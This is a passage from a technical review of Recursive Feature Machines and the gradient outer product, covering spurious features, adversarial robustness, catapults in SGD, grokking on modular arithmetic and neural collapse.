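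The polynomial x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, with every coordinate equal to +1 or −1, shows why the hierarchy helps. The first fit detects the linear term, so x₁ receives a large weight. Examples with x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1 are then far apart, and the next fit treats them almost as separate problems. Within each group, x₁x₂ is linear in x₂, so x₂ becomes easy to detect, and x₃ follows in the same way. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has no linear term to start the process. This result goes further than the 2026 theorem of Zhu and colleagues on the central subspace, which covers a single fit, but it applies to single coordinates, not arbitrary directions.

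### Irrelevant inputs and further rounds

An RFM should be good at ignoring irrelevant columns, and Gupta and colleagues tested this in a student project at UC San Diego. They generated 1,000 examples with normally distributed inputs and the target

5x₁³ + 2x₂² + 10x₃.

They then raised the number of input columns from 5 to 2,000, with all but three of them noise, and repeated the experiment 100 times. The test error fell until about 100 columns, rose until about 500, and then declined slowly up to 2,000, even though more noise should make the task harder. The curve kept this shape when they changed the number of examples, added noise to the labels or used a linear target.

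Gupta and colleagues see a resemblance to double descent, in which a neural network's error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows, but they say this needs more analysis. The fixed Laplace kernel showed the same pattern with earlier turning points, at about 50 and 200 columns, so feature learning cannot be the only cause.

The set-up may also partly explain why the error falls as the number of columns grows. The inputs were rescaled according to the number of columns to control their spread, apparently before the target was computed. If the rescaling divided each column by the square root of that number, the target's variance would fall by about three quarters between 500 and 2,000 columns, and the error would decline even for a model that had learned nothing. Measuring the error relative to the target's variance would settle the question.

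There is better evidence that RFMs tend to peak after three or four rounds, and the form MBM may explain why. A direction that loses weight in one round has smaller gradients in the next, whether the direction was irrelevant or the early fit was poor. Selecting the best round on held-out data limits the damage, but it leaves fewer examples for training and does not correct an M that was wrong from the start. Ordinary RFMs can learn modular arithmetic from clean examples, but they lag behind neural networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data. *K-Inverse-RFM* proposes a modified RFM to narrow this gap.

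### Adversarial robustness

Additional rounds can also make a model more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) measured how many test images a model still classified correctly when an attacker could change them within a given limit. They compared fixed kernels, RFMs with up to five rounds, and fully connected and convolutional networks, mainly on small greyscale images of clothing, Japanese characters and digits.

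Kernel machines lost accuracy more slowly than normally trained networks as the limit grew, in some cases by 40 percentage points. RFMs kept nearly all of this advantage and were almost always more robust than the fully connected networks. But they were clearly less robust than the fixed kernel on characters and digits, and about as robust on clothing. The RFM with a Laplace kernel became less robust with more rounds, even though feature learning can improve accuracy on unaltered images.

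This trade-off is plausible because updating M stretches distances along the directions to which the prediction is most sensitive, and an attacker looks for the same directions. However, better features can outweigh this effect. On photographs of house numbers, the RFM with a Gaussian kernel was the most robust model because feature learning raised its ordinary accuracy by 20 percentage points.

Uninformative gradients can make a model look more robust than it is, so Yadav and colleagues also tested RFMs with attacks that do not use gradients. They found no sign of this problem. They acknowledge that the main attacks were designed for neural networks, so tests with them may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. Most of the evidence also comes from simple image datasets on which kernel machines are competitive, and there is no proof that the advantage holds in general.

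## Spurious features, simplicity bias and pruning

Re-weighting by the AGOP strengthens whatever a predictor already relies on, including cues that only happen to accompany the label. In their 2022 preprint, Radhakrishnan and colleagues argued that two familiar problems with neural networks therefore follow from the ansatz. One is simplicity bias, the tendency to use the simplest cue when several predict the label equally well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) had already dealt with this problem. The other is reliance on spurious features, which correlate with the label but do not cause it. For example, some networks detect band-aids by the fingers in the picture, or malignant skin lesions by surgical ink marks.

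### What the argument assumes

The explanation has four steps:

1. A simple cue, such as a coloured patch, correlates strongly with the label.
2. The output of a trained network therefore changes more when one perturbs this cue than when one perturbs other features.
3. The cue therefore dominates the AGOP.
4. By the ansatz, the first layer amplifies the directions that dominate the AGOP, so feature learning reinforces the cue.

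The weak point in the AGOP explanation of simplicity bias is the claim that the output responds most to the simple cue. The AGOP is computed from a trained network, and if that network's output responds mainly to the cue, the network already has the bias that needs explaining. A strong correlation between the cue and the label cannot explain the bias, because in the cases that define simplicity bias the other features correlate with the label just as strongly.

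Suppose two input coordinates, x₁ and x₂, both equal the label, which is +1 or −1. The functions x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 all fit the data perfectly. A linear network with one hidden neuron can compute any of them, and its weights satisfy the ansatz exactly in each case. The ansatz is therefore compatible with any preference between the two coordinates and cannot explain why training produces a particular one.

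The size of the cues may break the tie instead. Suppose x₁ is three times the label and x₂ is the label itself. Gradient descent on a linear model, starting from zero, converges to 0.3x₁ + 0.1x₂, because each weight grows in proportion to its input. The larger cue then supplies 90% of the output. A linear RFM that re-weights each coordinate separately, with exponent 1/2, raises this share to 96% in the second round and 99% in the third. Re-weighting by the AGOP therefore strengthens the preference for the larger cue, but the preference comes from the first fit, before the AGOP is used.

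Cues can also differ in complexity. Kernel ridge regression learns the low-degree parts of a target first, so with limited data it will rely more on a linear cue than on one that requires multiplying coordinates. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies this kind of bias in neural networks when the true signal depends on the product of two coordinates. For each neuron, the proof compares the loss gradient's component along the signal with its component along the shortcut.

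Experiments with a spurious pixel added to MNIST digits confirm that the feature a network favors depends on details outside the ansatz. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, an optimizer that gives the directions of a weight update roughly equal strength. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the dominant cue and SGD did better than Muon. When the pixel was bright, SGD concentrated on it and did worse, while Muon learned both cues at the same time. The strength of the simplicity bias therefore depended on the optimizer, and whether the bias helped depended on the pixel's brightness.

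The gradient outer product can also be the same for networks that SGD favours and networks it doesn't. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) considers targets that vary along a single direction. All networks that fit such a target exactly have the same gradient outer product, whether or not their hidden neurons all point along that direction, but SGD favours those whose neurons do.

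### Digits, stars and lipstick

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the explanation on three image tasks. In the first, they joined photographs from CIFAR-10 to handwritten digits from MNIST, so that either half could reveal the class. They trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 64 neurons on 50,000 of these images. The diagonal of its first-layer NFM, which holds one value per pixel and colour, was large almost only where the digits were. The Pearson correlation between the NFM and the AGOP was 0.85, lower than any first-layer value in the earlier table for faces and house numbers.

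It is unsurprising that the network relied more on the digits than on the photographs. Fully connected networks classify MNIST digits almost perfectly but do poorly on CIFAR-10, where objects appear in many positions and against many backgrounds. For this architecture, the digit is both the simpler cue and the one that works better on new images.

The second task used 1,000 photographs of planes and trucks, each with a small star in the upper left corner, gold for trucks and black for planes. The star fits in a 7 × 8 pixel rectangle, 0.6% of the image, yet the NFM and the AGOP both indicated that the network relied on it alone. A similar network learned the star only after a long delay when the training set contained far more planes than trucks.

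The star predicts every label in the training set, so the network can ignore the vehicles without losing training accuracy. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) studies a less extreme case, in which simple features are predictive only for certain subgroups of the data, and finds that the more complex features keep some predictive power. The paper compares the result to a decision tree with several levels, whereas a network with extreme simplicity bias resembles a tree with a single split. It also cites earlier work in which networks trained on spurious correlations still encoded the true features, which researchers recovered by retraining only the last layer. The earlier layers of such networks must pass on some directions that have little effect on the output, which fits poorly with a strict reading of the ansatz.

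The third task had no planted cue. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network on 40,000 CelebA photographs to detect lipstick. It reached 90.79% test accuracy, but the diagonals of the NFM and the AGOP highlighted the eyes. To check this, they replaced the lips in every test image with those of one person, and then did the same with the eyes, using the AGOP to decide which pixels to replace. They repeated the test with an RFM. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost.

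| Part replaced | Neural network | RFM |
|---|---|---|
| Lips | 3.66 | 6.02 |
| Eyes | 27.22 | 39.06 |

When every picture had the same eyes, the network's accuracy was about 64%, not far above guessing. This experiment is the most informative of the three because it changes the images and measures the effect. The AGOP describes the response to infinitely small changes, so it might not have predicted the effect of replacing a whole region.

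However, the comparison is not quite even, because the eye pixels were chosen using the AGOP as those to which the output was most sensitive. Replacing them was therefore likely to have a larger effect than replacing a region chosen for other reasons. Replacing an equally large region with low AGOP values would have been a useful control. The network may also have been unusually small, as the preprint describes it in one place as having five hidden layers and in another as having two hidden layers of five neurons each. If the second description is correct, the network could respond to at most five directions in the 27,648-dimensional pixel space.

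The lipstick result also fits the simplicity argument less well than the other two. Eyes are not obviously simpler than lips. The experiment did not measure simplicity independently of what the network used, and calling the eyes "simple" because the network relied on them would be circular. A more natural explanation is that eye make-up often accompanies lipstick and that dark lashes stand out more than lip colour in a small photograph.

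The method finds spurious features regardless of why the network prefers them, and it does not depend on the ansatz. If the ansatz holds, the same features should also be identifiable from the weights, without any data.

### Keeping 2% of the pixels

The diagonals of these matrices are close to zero for most pixels, which suggests that a network could do without those pixels. For several CelebA tasks, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and kept the 2% of pixel values (553 of 27,648) with the largest entries on the diagonal of the first-layer NFM. They then trained a network of the same design from new random weights on the masked images, and report that accuracy consistently improved.

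They did the same with RFMs, using a separate threshold for each task:

| Task | Pixels kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 1.42% | 90.92% | 94.06% |
| Mustache | 1.66% | 88.15% | 91.32% |
| Goatee | 3.40% | 89.40% | 91.19% |
| Eyebrows | 1.44% | 74.36% | 78.11% |
| Rosy cheeks | 2.43% | 86.66% | 88.72% |
| Smiling | 1.76% | 89.62% | 91.24% |

The gains average 2.6 percentage points. Setting the discarded pixels' weights to zero helps an RFM even though its matrix M already gives them little weight, because many small weights together add noise to the distances between images. For example, if 500 relevant pixels each have weight 1 and 27,000 irrelevant ones each have weight 0.01, the irrelevant pixels account for about a third of the squared distance between two images, assuming that all pixels vary equally.

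Radhakrishnan and colleagues present the sparsity of the matrices as direct evidence for the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network when trained alone. Researchers usually look for such subnetworks by training the full network, deleting the smallest weights and resetting the rest to their initial values. The "winning ticket" is a set of connections together with their random initial values.

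The pixel experiment deletes inputs and keeps every hidden neuron, so it does not test this. The first layer shrinks from about 28 million weights to 566,000, but only because it receives fewer pixels. The new network also starts from new random weights, so its success cannot depend on a lucky initialization of the old one. The experiment is better described as feature selection, the standard statistical technique of discarding uninformative variables before fitting a model. Testing whether the NFM selects pixels especially well would require comparing it with other selection methods, such as ranking pixels by their correlation with the label.

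Pruning in this way would also make a spurious feature harder to remove. In the lipstick classifier, it would probably keep the eyes and discard much of the mouth, so the retrained network would have little besides the eyes to use. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs would not reveal the problem, because the same correlation holds in them.

### Spikes in the training loss

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) also use the AGOP, in *Catapults in SGD*, to explain how spikes in the training loss can lead to a better network. With large step sizes, the loss often jumps sharply and returns to its previous level within a few steps. They argue that these spikes improve the network's features.

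Their account of the spikes uses the tangent kernel, an n × n matrix whose entry for two training examples is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to all the weights. Let λᵢ be its eigenvalues. For squared error, one step of size η multiplies the error along the i-th eigenvector by approximately

1 − 2ηλᵢ/n.

If η exceeds n/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, this factor is below −1 for the first eigenvector, and the error in that direction grows. For example, with λ₁/n = 0.25 and η = 6, the factor is −2, so the error doubles in size at each step. Along an eigenvector with λᵢ/n = 0.05, the factor is 0.4 and the error keeps shrinking. In a neural network, the growing error also changes the weights in a way that lowers λ₁. Once λ₁/n has fallen to 0.15, the factor is −0.8 and the loss comes down again. Researchers call this rise and fall in the loss a catapult.

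SGD produces catapults repeatedly because each batch has its own tangent kernel, which gives some batches a lower limit on the step size than others. Small batches vary more, so the step size exceeds their limits more often. In three networks trained on 128 images, 95% to 97% of the increases in loss occurred when the step size was above the current batch's limit.

To measure feature learning, Zhu and colleagues calculated the cosine between the network's AGOP and the target's EGOP. This is a different comparison from the ansatz, since it does not involve the NFM. One target was the product of two out of 100 normally distributed coordinates, with 2,000 training examples:

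| Batch size | Cosine with the target's EGOP | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 2,000 (all examples) | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Always predicting zero would give a loss of about 1, so even the best of these networks learned only part of the target. But smaller batches led to more catapults, a higher cosine and a lower test loss. When the step size was 20 times smaller, which prevents catapults, batch size had little effect on test performance. Repeatedly raising the step size in ordinary gradient descent also triggered catapults, and the cosine and test performance improved as the number of catapults increased. For a target proportional to ‖x‖, which depends on all directions equally, catapults improved neither, as one would expect if their benefit comes from finding a few relevant directions.

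These controls support a link between large steps and better features, but networks can also learn better features without catapults. In the same experiments, networks that started from smaller random weights reached the highest cosine and the lowest test error. The networks with catapults started from large weights, so catapults may help mainly by moving networks away from fixed-kernel behaviour. In Kumar's simulations, too, the AGOP came to match the target's directions while the loss was almost flat.

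The evidence from photographs is weaker because the true target is unknown. Zhu and colleagues instead used the AGOP of a more accurate network, which had a test accuracy of 97.2% on house numbers and 95.7% on glasses. A rising cosine means the network is becoming more like the more accurate one, which is unsurprising if its own accuracy is rising. If the more accurate network relied on a spurious feature, learning the same feature would also raise the cosine.

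*Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) compares two-layer linear networks trained with different step sizes, after the same total amount of training. Larger steps and falling sharpness (the steepest curvature of the loss) were more clearly associated with better alignment of the tangent kernel than with better alignment of the AGOP. This result raises doubts about how specific the AGOP's role is, but linear networks are a limited test because their gradient outer product is the same at every input.

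Large steps can also reduce reliance on spurious features. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found this across several datasets, architectures and optimizers in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. They attribute the effect to examples in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. With large steps, the network makes confident mistakes on these examples, and these mistakes strongly influence later updates. The planes and trucks included no such examples, because the star always indicated the correct label.

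## Grokking without a neural network

The planes and trucks also provided a small example of grokking, in which test accuracy rises sharply long after a model has fitted its training data. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network on 500 planes and only 53 trucks. Each photograph had a small star in the corner, black for one class and white for the other. The network fitted almost the whole training set without any visible feature learning, and its accuracy on 1,600 test photographs, half of them trucks, stayed at roughly 80%. As training continued, the NFM gave more weight to the star's pixels, and test accuracy rose to 99.38% (ten errors).

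The imbalance helps to explain the delay. A network can get 90% of the training set right by always answering "plane", so it only has to memorise 53 trucks to fit the rest. If a network with 80% test accuracy recognised every test plane, it missed two in five test trucks.

However, the late improvement came from a planted cue that the test photographs shared, so it counts as generalisation only in a generous sense. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of changing features from that of continued gradient descent, which can keep lowering the loss after every training label is right. An RFM without a ridge makes this separation possible because it fits the labels exactly in every round, and only its feature matrix M carries over to the next.

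### Modular addition as a learning task

Modular addition gives the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For p = 61, 40 + 30 gives 9. There are 61² = 3,721 pairs of numbers from 0 to 60, and a model is trained on the answers for some of them and must predict the rest.

The inputs are one-hot: each number becomes a list of p entries, all 0 except for a 1 in that number's position. Joining the two lists gives one input of length 2p. For p = 3, the fact 1 + 2 = 0 becomes the input (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) with the label (1, 0, 0). This encoding hides the order of the numbers, since the list for 5 is as far from the list for 6 as from the list for 50.

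For a kernel with a fixed distance, the encoding is misleading. When the quadratic kernel (xᵀz)² compares a new pair (a, b) with the training pairs, it gives a positive score only to those with a in first place or b in second. All of these have a different sum, so every training pair with the correct sum scores zero. Under ordinary distance, too, the nearest training pairs always have the wrong sum.

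Alethea Power and colleagues first observed grokking in 2022, in transformers that learned tables of this kind. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) list several later explanations, most of which concern neural networks or how gradient descent trains them. In some, a network starts in a "lazy" regime, where it behaves like a fixed kernel machine, and only later enters a "rich" regime, where its features change. Others rely on weight decay, which slowly shifts the network from memorised answers to a general solution because the general solution produces the same outputs with smaller weights. Still others are based on the margin, the lead of the correct answer over the others, which can keep growing after accuracy reaches 100%.

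### Late generalisation in an RFM

In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Neil Mallinar and colleagues ran RFMs on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. They used the quadratic kernel (xᵀMz)² and a Gaussian kernel, both with exponent 1/2 and no ridge. Training accuracy was therefore 100%, and training loss was zero, from the first round.

With the quadratic kernel, test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose quickly to 100%. Tomàs and colleagues reproduced the result with both kernels, using a random half of the pairs for training.

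Other researchers have argued that such jumps can be a "mirage", because an answer is scored as wrong until it becomes the top choice, while the loss may improve steadily. Here the test loss was also flat during the first rounds. Averaging over 61 outputs might have hidden progress on the correct one, so Mallinar and colleagues also plotted the loss for that output alone, and it followed the same curve.

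The evidence for a jump is weaker when the amount of training data varies instead of the number of rounds. For addition modulo 97, test accuracy after 30 rounds rose sharply when the training set reached about 25% of the pairs, but test loss fell gradually as data was added. The sudden gain from more data may therefore be an artefact of using accuracy as the measure.

### Circulant features

M did change during the flat rounds. For addition, it ended up close to the form

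```
A   C
Cᵀ  A
```

where each block has p rows and p columns. The block A treats all numbers alike. C links the first number to the second and is a circulant matrix, in which each row is the previous row shifted one place to the right. For p = 3, this is

```
c₀  c₁  c₂
c₂  c₀  c₁
c₁  c₂  c₀
```

The entry in row i and column j depends only on j − i, modulo p. To see why this helps with addition, compare the pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′). Writing c(k) for cₖ, the off-diagonal blocks contribute

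c(b′ − a) + c(b − a′)

to xᵀMz. The two arguments differ by (a′ + b′) − (a + b), so they are equal exactly when the two pairs have the same sum.

For c = (1, −1, 0), and leaving out A, the square of this expression averages 8/3 over all pairs with the same sum as (a, b), and 2/3 over all pairs with any other given sum. On average, the kernel now assigns the highest similarity to pairs with the correct answer, which previously scored zero. For prime p, the same is true of any c whose entries are not all equal. This is because the average for pairs whose sum differs by k is proportional to R(0) + R(k), where R(k) is the sum of c(u)c(u + k) over all u, and R(k) is largest at k = 0.

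Subtraction needs a matrix that is constant along the other diagonals, and Mallinar and colleagues call both kinds circulant. For multiplication and division, M has no obvious pattern beyond its blocks until one reorders the numbers by their discrete logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition. For example, the successive powers of 2 modulo 5 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, after which they repeat. To multiply 4 = 2² by 3 = 2³, one adds the exponents to get 5, which is 1 modulo 4, so the answer is 2¹ = 2.

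Mallinar and colleagues tracked the changes in M with two progress measures. Circulant deviation measures how much the entries along each diagonal of C vary, relative to the size of C. It is zero when C is exactly circulant. AGOP alignment is the cosine similarity between the current AGOP and the final one. Circulant deviation fell almost linearly over the first ten rounds, and AGOP alignment rose while the test loss was still flat.

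The change in both measures is informative because it was gradual and began before the test loss changed. The growing resemblance to the final matrix is unsurprising in itself, since the sequence of matrices converges. Neither measure could have predicted the jump in advance, because one requires knowing the form of the solution and the other requires the finished model.

To test whether this structure is enough, Mallinar and colleagues filled C with random numbers between 0 and 1, transformed the inputs with the resulting matrix, and trained an ordinary Gaussian kernel machine once. The kernel machine did better than the RFM on both addition and multiplication. In a separate test on addition modulo 97, making M exactly circulant in each round made accuracy rise earlier.

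C therefore doesn't need particular values, but even a random circulant matrix contains the cyclic order of the numbers, which the one-hot encoding had removed. The experiment indicates that finding this order is the difficult part of the task, but it doesn't show how the RFM finds it.

### The link to Fourier features

The eigenvectors of every circulant matrix are waves. For p = 3, one of them is (1, ω, ω²), where ω is a complex number that stands for a third of a turn around a circle. On this wave, the number a corresponds to the rotation ωᵃ. Multiplying two rotations adds their angles,

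ωᵃωᵇ = ωᵃ⁺ᵇ,

and a full turn leads back to the start, so the numbers add modulo p. For 1 + 2, the product is ω³ = 1 = ω⁰, and the answer is 0. The Fourier multiplication algorithm does this for waves of every frequency and compares the products with those expected for each possible answer. Earlier studies, including one by Neel Nanda and colleagues, argued that networks trained on modular arithmetic implement this algorithm, possibly with only some of the frequencies.

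Mallinar and colleagues prove that a quadratic kernel machine can also implement the Fourier algorithm attributed to neural networks, if it is trained on all p² pairs and given a suitable block-circulant matrix for each possible answer. The theorem therefore does not cover generalisation to unseen pairs, and its setup differs from that of an RFM, which learns a single matrix for all answers. Although infinitely many functions agree on the one-hot inputs and differ on other inputs, the kernel machine in the theorem arrives at the same function as the one attributed to networks. Mallinar and colleagues conjecture that this implicit Fourier representation lets RFMs learn from only part of the table.

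The task also has a low-dimensional solution. Each of the two input numbers can be mapped to a point on a circle, which takes two coordinates, so a function of four coordinates can compute the answer, and its AGOP has rank 4. But neither the RFMs nor the networks learned low-rank features, so they did not grok this task by recovering a small central subspace.

### Networks and the AGOP penalty

Mallinar and colleagues looked for the same features in networks with one hidden layer, 1,024 neurons and the squaring function as φ. They trained the networks on half of the pairs modulo 61, using AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The NFM and the square root of the AGOP both had circulant blocks, and their Pearson correlation was between 0.92 and 0.96 for the four operations. The progress measures improved for five to ten epochs while the test loss was still high, although circulant deviation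 started to fall later for addition and subtraction.

Random circulant matrices also helped the neural networks. When trained on only 17.5% of the pairs, networks with inputs transformed this way reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks with ordinary one-hot inputs had not reached it after 3,000.

Earlier studies had argued that networks need weight decay to grok modular arithmetic. Weight decay on the first layer penalises ‖W‖², which is the trace of the NFM. If the NFM is proportional to a power of the AGOP, penalising the trace of the AGOP should have a similar effect. Mallinar and colleagues tested this by training networks with plain SGD on 40% of the pairs. Test accuracy reached 100% with either penalty, but not without one.

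This fits the ansatz but is weak evidence for it. The trace of the AGOP is the average squared size of the network's gradients, so penalising it favours smooth functions whether or not the ansatz holds. Even if the ansatz holds with an exponent of 1/2, the two penalties differ, because the trace of the NFM corresponds to the sum of the square roots of the AGOP's eigenvalues, not the sum of the eigenvalues.

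Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, arrived at the same penalty by a different argument. In a ReLU network without biases, the output at x equals J(x)x, where J is the Jacobian. Any part of J(x) at right angles to x has no effect on this output, so gradient descent can lower the loss at x without removing it. Penalising ‖J(x)‖² removes it. The average of ‖J(x)‖² over the data is the trace of the AGOP. Walker and colleagues call a network normal-aligned if every row of J(x) is a multiple of x at each training point, and they call their method GrokAlign.

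The researchers trained fully connected networks from ten random starts per task and counted the epochs until the networks grokked. In the XOR and sparse parity tasks, the label depends on whether an odd number of certain input bits are on.

| Task | Ordinary training | GrokAlign | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 148 | 97 | 1.5 |
| Sparse parity | 2,000 | 101 | 19.8 |
| MNIST, cross-entropy loss | 2,070 | 329 | 6.3 |
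| MNIST, squared error | 7,630 | 1,170 | 6.5 |
| Modular addition | 265 | 166 | 1.6 |

On modular addition, the rival method Grokfast gave no significant speed-up, and training with OrthoGrad never led to grokking. The counts are in epochs, and the penalty requires extra gradient calculations, so it saves proportionally less computing time than the epoch counts suggest.

The speed-up is good evidence that the penalty helps, but alignment is a less convincing explanation. Walker and colleagues construct a perfectly aligned network that has one neuron for each training example and merely memorises the data. For modular addition, perfect alignment with equally large Jacobians would make the AGOP proportional to the average of xxᵀ. The off-diagonal blocks of that matrix only show which pairs are in the training set, whereas in trained networks these blocks are circulant. For this task, Walker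 and colleagues measured a weaker property in a transformer, the alignment between x and the sum of the rows of J(x), and found that it increased with test accuracy.

### Symmetric training sets

An RFM can fail at modular addition even when trained on almost the entire addition table. Tomàs and colleagues held out only the 61 pairs of the form (a, a) and trained on the other 3,660, and test accuracy was 0%. They then randomly removed more pairs from the training set. For multiplication, they held out a different set of pairs with the same kind of symmetry.

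| Task and kernel | No further pairs removed | Some removed | More removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, Gaussian | 0% | 98% (1 pair) | – |
| Addition, quadratic | 0% | 62% (100 pairs) | 91% (200 pairs) |
| Multiplication, Gaussian | 0% | 13% (10 pairs) | 98% (20 pairs) |
| Multiplication, quadratic | 0% | 65% (100 pairs) | 97% (200 pairs) |

With the Gaussian kernel, removing one training example from the addition task thus raised accuracy from 0% to 98%. Tomàs and colleagues explain this with the symmetries of addition. For each k, the reflection

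(a, b) → (b − k, a + k)

leaves the sum unchanged, and each pair is its own mirror image under exactly one reflection, the one with k = b − a. The pairs (a, a) are their own mirror images under the swap, k = 0. Without them, the training set consists entirely of mirror-image pairs such as (2, 5) and (5, 2). The RFM learns only that swapping the numbers leaves the answer unchanged, which is no help with (2, 2).

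Removing one example at random breaks this symmetry. When Tomàs and colleagues removed (a, b) and (b, a) together, the symmetry remained, and accuracy stayed near zero no matter how many such pairs they removed. Moving some of the held-out pairs into the training set did not improve accuracy on the others.

In another experiment, the RFM started with a matrix M that encodes a single reflection and trained on a random half of the pairs modulo 29. It correctly answered exactly those test pairs whose mirror image was in the training set. On a symmetric training set, starting with a matrix that encodes a different reflection restored 100% accuracy, so broken symmetry in the data is not strictly necessary.

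Part of this pattern follows from the AGOP of the Fourier algorithm. A predictor that already computed modular addition this way would have an AGOP with identity matrices as diagonal blocks and a circulant C, where c(k) is the share of training pairs with b − a = k. If the training set contains every pair, the shares are equal and C carries no information about sums. A random half of the table has unequal shares, which produce a generic circulant. Holding out one pair changes a single c(k), which identifies only the reflection under which that pair is its own mirror image. The RFM should then fail on that pair, and Tomàs and colleagues found that it did.

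The calculation does not explain why the RFM still fails when mirror-image pairs are removed, since removing them also makes the shares unequal. The AGOP of a correct solution does not determine whether an RFM starting from the identity matrix will reach that solution, and Tomàs and colleagues offer experiments but no proof on this point.

### Corrupted arithmetic

In *K-Inverse-RFM*, Gil Pasternak trained RFMs and networks on half of the pairs modulo 61 and replaced between 2% and 32% of the training labels with wrong ones. The networks' test accuracy stayed above 80%, but the RFMs' accuracy dropped steeply. With 32% of the labels wrong, the gap between them was 68 percentage points.

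To find the source of the gap, Pasternak gave a Laplace kernel machine the first-layer features of a network trained with 16% wrong labels. The kernel machine's accuracy was close to perfect at every noise level and higher than the network's. Random circulant features also gave much higher accuracy than an ordinary RFM. A kernel machine with good features can therefore stay accurate despite wrong labels, so the weakness lies in how the RFM learns its features. This is plausible because label noise enters the AGOP when there is almost no ridge regularization.

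RFMs also did worse when Pasternak drew the training examples with replacement, so that some pairs appeared several times and others not at all. The repeats themselves did not lower accuracy, which depended almost linearly on the number of different pairs.

K-Inverse-RFM changes the algorithm in three ways. It replaces the labels y with K⁻¹y, where K is the kernel matrix, before solving for the coefficients. It averages the AGOP over several rounds, giving more weight to rounds with low training loss, and it uses a larger ridge. On data with wrong labels, the modified version closed 64% of the gap to networks on average and performed about as well as they did up to about 14% label noise.

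Pasternak attributes the improvement to shared information between the possible answers, but multiplying by K⁻¹ acts on each output separately, so this step alone does not combine them. It gives more weight to the parts of the labels that lie along eigenvectors of K with small eigenvalues, which are the hardest to fit with the kernel. The ridge was also a thousand times as large as in the ordinary RFM, which could by itself reduce the effect of wrong labels. Testing each change separately would show how much the new labels contribute. The reported accuracies are each model's best on the test set during training, so all of them are somewhat inflated.

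### Implications for grokking in networks

The RFM results show that grokking does not require a neural network, gradient descent, weight decay or a falling training loss. It also does not require an initial phase without feature learning, since M moved towards its final form from the first rounds. Mallinar and colleagues also saw little sign of a switch from lazy to rich training in their neural networks, because most of the progress measures improved early.

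But a factor can cause grokking in networks without being necessary for grokking in general. In the test of the AGOP penalty, the network without regularisation did not generalise fully, whereas the RFM needed no regularisation. A theory of grokking in networks has to explain this difference. The delays could also have different causes, since an RFM takes about eight complete refits and a network can take thousands of small steps.

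The strongest evidence that neural networks and RFMs learn by a common process is that both learn block-circulant features and both benefit from random ones. This does not show that the process depends on the AGOP specifically, because an RFM that uses FACT instead also learns modular arithmetic. The gap between networks and RFMs on data with wrong labels is evidence that networks have some further way of finding these features. Training networks on the symmetric sets of Tomàs and colleagues would be a useful test, because an ordinary RFM cannot generalise from them.

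## Neural collapse and low-rank weights

After a classifier has fitted its training data, its features often settle into a pattern called neural collapse. Inputs of the same class have nearly identical last-layer features, and the classes lie symmetrically around their common mean. Papyan, Han and Donoho documented the pattern in three types of image classifier on seven datasets in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). Later studies also found it in earlier layers, where it is called deep neural collapse.

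### Measuring collapse

The first measure compares two kinds of variation. Let μ_c be the average feature vector h of class c, and μ the average over all classes. The within-class covariance Σ_W is the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over the examples, and the between-class covariance Σ_B is the average of (μ_c − μ)(μ_c − μ)ᵀ over the classes. The usual measure is the variability ratio

tr(Σ_W) / tr(Σ_B),

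which is zero when every example sits exactly at its class mean.

For example, let one class have features (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the other (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The ratio of within-class to between-class variance is 1. Multiplying all four vectors by diag(1, 0.1) shrinks the second coordinate, which does not distinguish the classes, and the ratio falls to 0.01.

The second measure describes how the class means are arranged. Under full collapse, they are equally far from μ, and any two of them form the same angle at μ, with cosine −1/(C − 1) for C classes. This is the widest angle that all pairs can share. It is 180 degrees for two classes, 120 for three and about 96 for ten. The arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame and requires C − 1 dimensions.

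Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy and robustness improved as networks collapsed. But *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that, in some settings, more collapse on the training data can accompany worse test performance. Collapse alone is therefore not evidence that a network has found useful features.

### The unconstrained features model

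Most theories of collapse use the unconstrained features model. It drops every layer except the last and treats the feature vectors hₚ as free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce any features at all. Training then minimises

average of [ℓ(Whₚ, yₚ) + α‖hₚ‖²] + β‖W‖²

over W and all the hₚ, where ℓ is the loss, yₚ the label, and α and β are positive penalties.

Within-class collapse has a short proof. For a fixed W, each hₚ appears only in its own term, ℓ(Whₚ, yₚ) + α‖hₚ‖². With squared error or cross-entropy, this term has a single minimum that depends only on the label, so all examples with the same label get the same features. The symmetric arrangement is harder to derive, but *CÆNL* (2026) cites a proof for cross-entropy that all global minima have it and that every other critical point is a strict saddle, from which the loss can still decrease.

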